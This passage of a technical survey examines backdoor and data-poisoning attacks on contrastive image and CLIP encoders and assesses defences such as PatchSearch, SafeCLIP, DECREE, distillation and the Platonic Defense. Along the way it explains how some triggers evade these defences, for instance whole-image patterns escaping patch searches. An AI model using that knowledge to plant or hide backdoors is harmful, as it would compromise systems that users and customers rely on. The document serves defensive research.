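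Whether that works depends on how the system uses its references. Suppose it averages them, and alteration moves every embedding to the same point, 90 degrees from the true embedding. The average embedding of n unaltered and k altered photos then has a cosine of n/√(n² + k²) with the true one, which falls below a threshold of 0.35 once there are about 2.7 altered photos for each unaltered one. If the system instead uses the nearest photo, as in the tests by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, no number of altered photos is enough.

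A tool could give each user secret random noise, so that an operator can't learn to undo it by running the public software. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe this as an open problem, and secret noise still wouldn't stop an operator who waits. They conclude that people need laws instead. Disguises worn in front of a camera are different, because the wearer can adapt to the current recogniser.

*Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey from August, treats face filters and unlearnable examples as successive layers of protection. The filters act before photos reach a recogniser, and unlearnable examples limit what a model can learn from photos that are scraped anyway. Using both doesn't answer the objection about timing, because the owner still has to choose both alterations before posting. For example, people can now use 2026 encoders on photos that were altered with LowKey in 2021.

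### Proving that somebody copied a dataset

A data owner can also use poisoning as a watermark. The owner adds a secret trigger to a small share of the images before release, then checks whether a suspect model responds to it. Unlike the protections above, this doesn't stop anyone from training on the data. Dai and colleagues tested whether watermarking works for contrastive learning, using four of the attacks on unlabelled images.

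The trigger doesn't have to change the model's answers. The owner sends the suspect model ordinary images of many kinds and the same images with the trigger, then computes

Δ = S′ − S,

where S′ is the average cosine similarity between the outputs for triggered images and S is the average for ordinary ones. Carlini and Terzis use the same difference in their backdoor z-score. If Δ is significantly above a chosen threshold, the owner concludes that the model trained on the marked data.

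For each trigger and dataset, Dai and colleagues compared four encoders trained on the marked data with twelve trained on other data. The table gives Δ for the encoders' embeddings.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, marked | CIFAR-10, highest unmarked | ImageNet-100, marked | ImageNet-100, highest unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on one class | 0.05–0.16 | 0.06 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| CTRL | 0.01–0.31 | 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
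| Bi-level trigger | 0.07–0.13 | 0.04 | 0.11–0.24 | 0.12 |
| Noisy Alignment | 0.14–0.56 | 0.10 | 0.14–0.60 | 0.05 |

Only Noisy Alignment separates the two groups completely on both datasets. It is also the easiest mark to see, because it joins two pictures and adds a patch. Its marked images have a structural similarity to the originals of 0.12 on CIFAR-10 and 0.22 on ImageNet-100, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.95 and 0.83 for the bi-level trigger.

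Dai and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.10 to 0.12 for the bi-level trigger on ImageNet-100 and report that thresholds up to about 0.12 catch every encoder trained on the marked data. But in their results table, a threshold of 0.10 would wrongly flag three of the twelve innocent encoders, and 0.12 would miss one of the four trained on the marked data. The trigger may affect innocent encoders because its design already moves images towards the target class, as the high success rates on clean encoders suggested earlier.

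Even a perfect result in this test would be weak evidence for an accusation, because zero false alarms among twelve innocent models is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 22%.

The owner may also have access only to a finished classifier. Noisy Alignment and the bi-level trigger remained detectable in most cases when the classifier gave a probability for each category, but detection was unreliable when it gave only the category's name. Both marks also produced large values of Δ in the probabilities after Dai and colleagues adapted the CIFAR-10 encoders to two other datasets. But they report no results for innocent encoders adapted in the same way, so it is hard to tell how much of the signal came from the marks.

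Fingerprinting is an alternative that doesn't change the data. It tests for natural effects of training, such as the embeddings of two crops being more similar when they come from a training image than from a new one. Dai and colleagues object that anyone can run such a test and falsely claim to own the dataset, whereas only the owner knows the secret trigger. But the two most detectable marks are also working backdoors, so honest customers who train on the marked data would get a backdoor too.

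## Finding and removing poison and backdoors

A company that trains its own encoder can search the training data for poison or change the training procedure. A customer who downloads an encoder has to inspect the weights, retrain them, or check each input during use. For example, Early Identity Pruning requires control of the training, while the rank check for edited weights requires only the weight file.

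### Why defences built for classifiers fail

In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) tested whether existing defences for backdoored classifiers also protect contrastive encoders. They planted the same kinds of trigger in both types of model, usually by altering 1% of the training images without changing any labels. One trigger was a small patch, and another was a wave pattern over the whole image, like CTRL's.

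In the classifiers, the loss on poisoned images fell to almost zero within a few passes through the data, long before the loss on clean images did. In contrastive training, the two losses fell at similar rates. A classifier can predict the class from the trigger alone, which is easier than learning to recognise a truck. A contrastive encoder has to match two crops of the same poisoned truck image and distinguish them from every other image in the batch. Some of those images also contain the trigger, so the encoder has to learn features of the truck as well.

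Poisoned images formed a separate cluster from clean images of the target class in the classifiers' embeddings, but mixed with them in the contrastive encoders' embeddings. With MoCo on CIFAR-100, about 31% of the nearest neighbours of a clean target-class image were poisoned, and roughly the same share were clean images of its own class.

The attack works by mixing the poisoned images with other trucks. The truck's features tie them to those trucks, while the trigger ties them to each other, so a trigger that is too strong can fail. With SimCLR, the attack succeeded 57% of the time with a patch 5 pixels wide, but only 0.1% with one 10 pixels wide.

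Several classifier defences rely on differences that disappear in contrastive and metric learning. Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates the training images whose loss falls fastest. SCAn tests whether the embeddings of one class look like a mixture of two groups. Neural Cleanse searches, for each class, for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign other images to that class, and reports a backdoor if one class needs an unusually small pattern.

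| Defence and trigger | Measure | Classifier | Contrastive encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning, wave pattern | Poison found when isolating 1% of images | 92.8% | 2.4% |
| SCAn, wave pattern | Poison found with 0.5% false alarms | 63.0% | 28.0% |
| SCAn, patch | Poison found with 2% false alarms | 85.5% | 76.7% |
| Neural Cleanse, wave pattern | Score (alarm above 2) | 1.47 | 0.72 |
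| Neural Cleanse, patch | Score (alarm above 2) | 4.57 | 1.09 |

Contrastive training doesn't explain all of these failures. Neural Cleanse missed the wave pattern even in the classifier, and SCAn did nearly as well on the contrastive encoder as on the classifier when the trigger was a patch. But the two kinds of training differ clearly under fine-pruning, which removes neurons that clean images rarely activate. Removing about 240 neurons stopped the classifier's backdoor with an acceptable loss of accuracy. In the contrastive encoders, attack success and accuracy fell together until almost no neurons were left.

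### Filtering unlabelled images

The poisoned images mixed with the target class but lay much closer to each other than clean images of any class did. Li and colleagues used this to build a filter that needs no clean data. They trained an encoder on the poisoned data, grouped the embeddings with the DBSCAN clustering method, deleted the densest groups, and trained a new encoder on the rest.

The tests of the filter used SimCLR on CIFAR-10. At a poison rate of 1%, the attack originally succeeded 98.3% of the time and accuracy was 82.1%. The counts of missed images below are calculated from the reported detection rates.

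| Poisoned images | Smallest group allowed | Poisoned images missed | Clean images deleted | Attack success after retraining | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 | 17 | 10.2% | 13.3% | 80.1% |
| 500 | 100 | 100 | 0.4% | 43.8% | 81.8% |
| 2,500 | 30 | 30 | 9.8% | 19.9% | 77.8% |
| 2,500 | 100 | 55 | 0.4% | 59.8% | 78.1% |

A filter has to catch almost all of the poison. In the last row, the filter caught 97.8%, but the 55 images it missed, about 0.1% of the dataset, were enough for the attack to succeed more than half the time. Another clustering method, OPTICS, found 99.6% of the poison at the 1% rate and deleted no clean images, but it took an hour and a half, compared with about 10 seconds for DBSCAN. Both methods look for groups, so they are unlikely to find an attack that needs only a handful of poisoned images.

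Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, search for the trigger itself. Their method, PatchSearch, also needs no clean data or labels:

1. Train an encoder on the suspect images and sort their embeddings into 1,000 clusters.
2. In a given image, find the region that most affects which cluster the image falls into, and cut out a square there.
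3. Paste the square onto 1,000 other images and count how many move to the first image's cluster. A trigger should move many of them, while an ordinary piece of a picture should move few.
4. Score two random images from each cluster, drop the quarter of clusters with the lowest scores, and repeat until no clusters remain.
5. Train a small classifier to recognise the 20 highest-scoring squares, then delete every image it flags.

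PatchSearch scores only about 8,000 of ImageNet-100's 127,000 images. Tejankar and colleagues tested it on the patch attack by Saha and colleagues, with 650 poisoned images and a newer version of MoCo. It deleted about 1,570 images, including 98.8% of the poisoned ones. After retraining, the trigger caused 40 false positives instead of 1,709, close to the 27 for an encoder trained on clean data. Accuracy fell from 70.6% to 70.2%. On a dataset without poison, PatchSearch deleted about 5% of the images, with little effect on accuracy.

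The search works only if the first encoder has learned the backdoor well. On a smaller encoder trained with MoCo v2, the attack caused about 700 false positives but was still too weak for PatchSearch to detect. Tejankar and colleagues solved this by filtering the data with a more vulnerable encoder and then training the smaller one on what remained.

PatchSearch also assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the main object in the picture. Tejankar and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may limit it against future attacks. Pasting five patches on each poisoned image did not defeat PatchSearch, but a pattern like CTRL's covers the whole image, so no small square contains it.

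*Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (Qian, Xue and colleagues, 2023) changes how the search locates the trigger. The method makes 256 copies of an image, covers a different square in each, and checks which copies move to another cluster or away from the centre of their own. If covering a region has this effect, the region may contain the trigger. The other steps are almost the same as in PatchSearch, and the method also relies on the trigger being a small patch.

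In the paper that introduced PoisonCAM, the method was far more precise than PatchSearch. But that paper's results for PatchSearch, obtained with the official PatchSearch code, were much worse than the original ones. All the figures below are for 650 poisoned images in ImageNet-100, with the same training method and type of encoder.

| | PatchSearch, original test | PatchSearch, repeated by Qian and colleagues | PoisonCAM |
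|---|---|---|---|
| Images deleted | 1,567 | 12,808 | 1,571 |
| Share of poisoned images found | 98.8% | 84.4% | 98.7% |
| Share of deleted images that were poisoned | 48.3% | 5.4% | 49.3% |
| Attack success after retraining | 0.8% | 4.8% | 0.7% |
| Accuracy after retraining | 70.2% | 66.9% | 69.7% |

PoisonCAM's results almost exactly match those originally reported for PatchSearch, so its comparison with a rerun of PatchSearch is better evidence that PatchSearch is hard to reproduce than that masking improves on it. The rerun failed mainly on two of the ten target categories, laptops and pirate ships, where the attack still succeeded 24.5% and 15.1% of the time after filtering.

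Both defences require training the encoder twice. Qian and colleagues suggest stopping the first run early, because encoders often learn the backdoor before training ends. With laptops as the target, the trigger caused 2,390 false positives after 60 of 200 passes and 2,593 at the end. With geese as the target, it caused only 566 after 60 passes and 1,758 at the end. A defender who doesn't know the target therefore can't tell when it is safe to stop.

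### Filtering image–caption pairs

In image–caption data, *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* reports what looks like the opposite signal, that the embeddings of poisoned examples have unusually sparse surroundings. It finds these examples with standard outlier detectors, which compare how crowded the space is around an item with how crowded it is around that item's neighbours.

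The poison rate probably explains why one filter flags dense groups and the other flags isolated points. Backdoors in image–caption data can work at a rate of 0.01%. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 pairs contains about one poisoned pair, whose embedding has no similar neighbours in the sample. At the 1% rate used by Li and colleagues, the same sample would contain about 100 poisoned examples, packed so tightly together that an outlier detector could miss them. A defender who doesn't know the poison rate may therefore need both kinds of filter.

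The paper also reports that Conceptual Captions contains an accidental backdoor, which a public OpenCLIP model had learned. So this kind of filter can be useful even if nobody has attacked the data.

### Changing the training

A developer who can't find the poison can try to make training less sensitive to it. One simple method is i-CutMix, which pastes a random piece of another picture into each training image. Tejankar and colleagues tested it alone and with PatchSearch against the same attack with 650 poisoned images.

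| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | False positives with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6% | 1,709 |
| i-CutMix | 75.6% | 242 |
| PatchSearch | 70.2% | 40 |
| Both | 75.2% | 19 |

This defence raises accuracy, so a developer might use it even without suspecting an attack. Tejankar and colleagues believe it makes the encoder rely on the whole image instead of a small region. Pasting black boxes or random noise instead had almost no effect on the backdoor, which suggests the pasted pieces need content of their own. A trigger that covers the whole image would probably survive better, since most of it remains visible after pasting.

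*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* introduces RoCLIP, a defence for models trained on image–caption pairs that needs no clean data. Every few passes through the data, RoCLIP replaces each image's caption with the one most similar to the image from a large, changing pool. If an attacker has paired a cat photo with captions about basketball, the photo will often get a caption about a cat instead.

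The paper reports that RoCLIP cut the success rate of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to 12.5% and that of backdoors to zero, while zero-shot accuracy stayed similar. Against attacks that poison up to 1% of the data, RoCLIP has to do the replacement more often, which lowers accuracy on some tasks.

SafeCLIP, the method in *Better Safe than Sorry*, first trains the image encoder on pairs of images and the text encoder on pairs of texts, so a false caption can't yet affect how its image is embedded. It then uses the cosine similarity between each image and its caption to divide the data into a safe set of well-matched pairs and a risky set of the rest. Only safe pairs get the usual CLIP loss. The encoders keep training separately on the risky images and texts, and the safe set grows over time. The paper reports that SafeCLIP cut the success rate of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to zero and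 that of backdoors from as much as 100% to zero, without harming CLIP's performance.

SafeCLIP depends on false pairs having low similarity at the start, so it has more difficulty stopping attacks like BadCLIP++ that keep the captions mostly accurate.

### Searching a finished encoder for a trigger

A customer with only a finished encoder can check whether some small pattern has an unusually large effect on it. DECREE, a detector from 2023, does this without labels or a downstream classifier. For an image x, let

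x* = (1 − m)·x + m·p,

where p is a candidate pattern and the mask m sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. With the encoder frozen, DECREE adjusts m and p to make the embeddings of many different altered images as similar as possible, while keeping the mask small. In a clean encoder, this should require covering much of the picture. If a tiny pattern is enough, DECREE reports a backdoor. The customer needs some ordinary images, but not the original training data.

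SSL-Cleanse, another method from 2023, adapts Neural Cleanse. It sorts unlabelled images into clusters, searches for the smallest pattern that moves other images into each cluster, and looks for a cluster whose pattern is unusually small. It then retrains the encoder to ignore that pattern. In tests on 1,200 encoders, retraining cut attack success to 0.3% on average with little loss of accuracy. Detection was correct 82.2% of the time on ImageNet-100, which is too low for a customer to treat a negative result as proof that an encoder is clean.

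Both searches favour small triggers, so a faint pattern over the whole image is harder to find. DECREE also assumes that triggered images end up close together, which the DRUPE attack prevents. Edits that hide or merge chosen people have no trigger to find.

### Retraining a finished encoder

A customer with clean data can try to remove a backdoor without finding it. CleanCLIP fine-tunes a suspect CLIP model on about 100,000 clean image–caption pairs with the loss

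L = λ₁·L(image and text) + λ₂·L(each alone),

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The first term is the usual CLIP loss. The second pulls together two views of the same image, and two versions of the same caption. It makes each encoder learn about its own kind of input, which weakens the false link between the trigger and the target's text.

CleanCLIP stopped most attacks that used an ordinary patch as the trigger, but the 2024 BadCLIP attack and BadCLIP++ still worked at least 89% of the time against it. CleanCLIP is therefore weak protection against an attacker who can fine-tune the model before publishing it.

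Distillation trains a new encoder, the student, to imitate the suspect encoder on clean images. Saha and colleagues measured how similar each image was to a set of reference images and turned these similarities into probabilities. If pⱼ is the suspect encoder's probability for reference image j, and qⱼ is the student's, the student's loss is

L = Σ pⱼ·log(pⱼ/qⱼ),

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The clean images don't contain the trigger, so the student never learns how the suspect encoder responds to it.

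They tested this on MoCo v2 encoders trained with 1% poison. The last row adds the PatchSearch result for the same attack.

| Defence | Clean images needed, as a share of ImageNet-100 | Accuracy | False positives with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 50.1% | 1,683 |
| Distillation | 25% | 44.6% | 38 |
| Distillation | 10% | 38.3% | 45 |
| Distillation | 5% | 32.1% | 54 |
| PatchSearch | none | 49.4% | 50 |

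Distillation removes nearly all of the backdoor even with 5% of the data, but at that level the encoder loses more than a third of its accuracy. PatchSearch reduces accuracy much less, so distillation makes sense mainly for customers who can't get the original training data.

The method does not depend on the trigger being a patch, although Saha and colleagues tested only patches. It would probably fail if the trigger were an ordinary object that also appeared in the clean images, such as a style of glasses, because the student might then copy the backdoor too. The student might also copy a merger of two people if their photos were in the clean set.

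Ordinary fine-tuning is less reliable. When Tejankar and colleagues retrained the whole encoder on 1% of the labels instead of training only a linear classifier, false positives fell from 1,709 to 686. Moving to a different task doesn't remove the backdoor either. Li and colleagues trained a SimCLR encoder on poisoned CIFAR-100 images and then a classifier for CIFAR-10. The classifier was 53.3% accurate on clean images and 18.1% on images with the trigger.

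Li and colleagues had more success with a kind of pruning that looks only at the weights. For each channel (a group of weights that detects one feature), it calculates an upper limit on how much a change in the input can affect the output. It removes channels whose limit exceeds

μ + u·σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation within a layer, and u is a setting. At a u of 2.4, attack success fell from 98.3% to 14.3%, close to the 10% expected by chance with ten classes, and accuracy fell from 82.1% to 80.4%. Their wave trigger covered the whole image, so this method does not depend on patches.

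But u had to be between 2.2 and 3.0, whereas values from 1.8 to 6.5 worked for a classifier. The method is called "data-free", but u was chosen by measuring accuracy at many settings, which requires labelled images. Pruning can also repair an encoder after incomplete filtering. When the density filter missed 100 poisoned images, pruning cut attack success from 43.8% to 12.6%, with a final accuracy of 79.6%.

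### Comparing one encoder with another

Instead of repairing an encoder, a customer can run a second one and check whether the two agree about each input. Embeddings from different encoders aren't directly comparable. Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024), in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, therefore train a linear translation

e′ = We + c,

where e is one face encoder's embedding and the matrix W and vector c move it into the other encoder's space. They fit W and c on unlabelled face photos, to make the cosine similarity between the two encoders' embeddings of the same photo as high as possible. During use, a low similarity raises an alarm. The method doesn't need to know which encoder is clean, or whether either one is.

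They tested backdoors that make one chosen impostor match one chosen victim when the photo contains a checkerboard or a small square. The encoders were versions of FaceNet and InsightFace, a separately trained face model. The table gives the share of triggered photos that raised no alarm. The ranges cover translation in both directions.

| Trigger and pair of encoders | Missed, with 1% false alarms | Missed, with 5% false alarms |
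|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard: backdoored FaceNet, clean FaceNet | 0.6–1.5% | 0% |
| Checkerboard: backdoored FaceNet, clean InsightFace | 37–49% | 2–13% |
| Checkerboard: two FaceNets with different backdoors | 31% | 2% |
| Small square: backdoored FaceNet, clean FaceNet | 11–13% | 4% |
| Small square: backdoored FaceNet, clean InsightFace | 32–33% | 5–7% |
| Small square: two FaceNets with different backdoors | 12% | 4% |

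This defence would raise many false alarms in an access system. At the 5% setting, 50 of every 1,000 ordinary visitors would set one off. Some detections at that setting may also come from the trigger's appearance rather than a backdoor, because the checkerboard raised an alarm on 27–31% of photos even when both encoders were clean.

Unnervik and colleagues note that an attacker could bypass the check by planting exactly the same backdoor in both encoders, which they consider difficult if the encoders come from different providers. It may be easier if both providers trained on the same poisoned public dataset. Pairs of similar encoders detect the backdoor best, but they are also more likely to share training data.

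The Platonic Defense, from June 2026, uses the same idea for general image encoders and doesn't rely on a linear translation. It takes its name from the hypothesis that large encoders come to represent images in similar ways even when developers train them separately. Chen and colleagues use two trusted reference encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP2. A small network receives all three embeddings of an image and calculates

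E = −(α·c + β),

where c is the average cosine similarity between its processed versions of the suspect embedding and the two reference embeddings, and α and β are learned constants. They train this network on clean ImageNet images, using embeddings of the same image as matches and embeddings of different images as mismatches. A high value of E means that the suspect encoder disagrees with the others.

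Chen and colleagues use a second version of the network to repair suspect embeddings. They add random noise to clean embeddings and train the network to restore the originals, using the reference embeddings as a guide. During use, the network moves a suspect embedding towards one that fits the references.

The defence needs no labels, poisoned examples or access to the suspect encoder's weights. Across seven attacks on image encoders, including CTRL, BadEncoder and DRUPE, repair cut average attack success from 99.2% to 3.4%. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.6% to 66.5%, compared with 77.5% on clean ones. On two attacks against CLIP, average attack success fell from 98.8% to zero. The defence therefore works on several kinds of triggers other than patches. It was least effective against Noisy Alignment, which still succeeded 18.2% of the time. Training the detection and repair versions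 together lowered this to 4.2%.

The repaired embeddings were slightly more accurate on clean images than the suspect encoder's own, which suggests that the repair adds information from the references. A customer who has two trusted encoders might do better to use one of them directly. The repair is more useful when a company has already built a product around the suspect encoder and replacing that encoder would be expensive.

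Chen and colleagues also tested the defence against an attacker who knows about it and can corrupt its references. They used four references for this test, adding AIMv2 and VLM2Vec.

| Corrupted references | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 0% |
| One, but not SigLIP2 | 59–60% | 0% |
| SigLIP2 only | 32.7% | 25.7% |
| Two, but not SigLIP2 | 50–53% | 0–0.5% |
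| SigLIP2 and one other | 4–8% | 46–78% |
| All except SigLIP2 | 34.9% | 3.9% |
| All four | 0% | 100% |

The defence depends more on SigLIP2 than on the number of clean references. Corrupting SigLIP2 alone did more harm than corrupting the other three references together. This matters because the standard version has only two references, one of which is SigLIP2. The test doesn't cover an attacker who can't alter the references but designs a backdoor whose embeddings look compatible with them.

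### What a guarantee would require

Attackers who design around a defence have repeatedly defeated methods that looked effective at first. A certified guarantee would rule this out, because it is a proof that no attacker who controls at most a given number of training examples can change a result. None of the defences above has such a guarantee at any poison rate.

The Platonic Defense comes with a mathematical bound, but it covers something else. Let γ be the average difference in E between mismatched and matched embeddings, and κ a limit on how widely E varies. Under certain assumptions, the probability of missing a mismatch is at most

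exp(−γ²/(8κ²)).

If γ is eight times κ, for example, this is about 0.03%. But "mismatch" here means that the suspect embedding comes from a randomly chosen other image. The bound doesn't apply if an attacker chooses an embedding that is harder to detect.

Certified guarantees exist for classifiers. One method, Deep Partition Aggregation, divides the training data into separate groups, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. An added example can affect only one group and therefore only one vote. If the winning answer leads by more than 2r votes, r poisoned examples can't change it. Levine and Feizi used this method in 2020 to certify at least half of CIFAR-10's test images against nine added training images, a poison rate of about 0.02%.

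The same vote could work for encoders if each one made its own final decision, such as whether two faces match. Even if all the encoders agreed, protecting against r poisoned examples would require at least 2r + 1 groups. Carlini and Terzis used three false pairs in targeted poisoning, so seven groups would be enough, each with about 430,000 of the 3 million pairs. The vote is less practical against their backdoor, which used 300 poisoned pairs. A developer would need 601 groups, and each encoder would have to learn from only about 5,000 captioned images.
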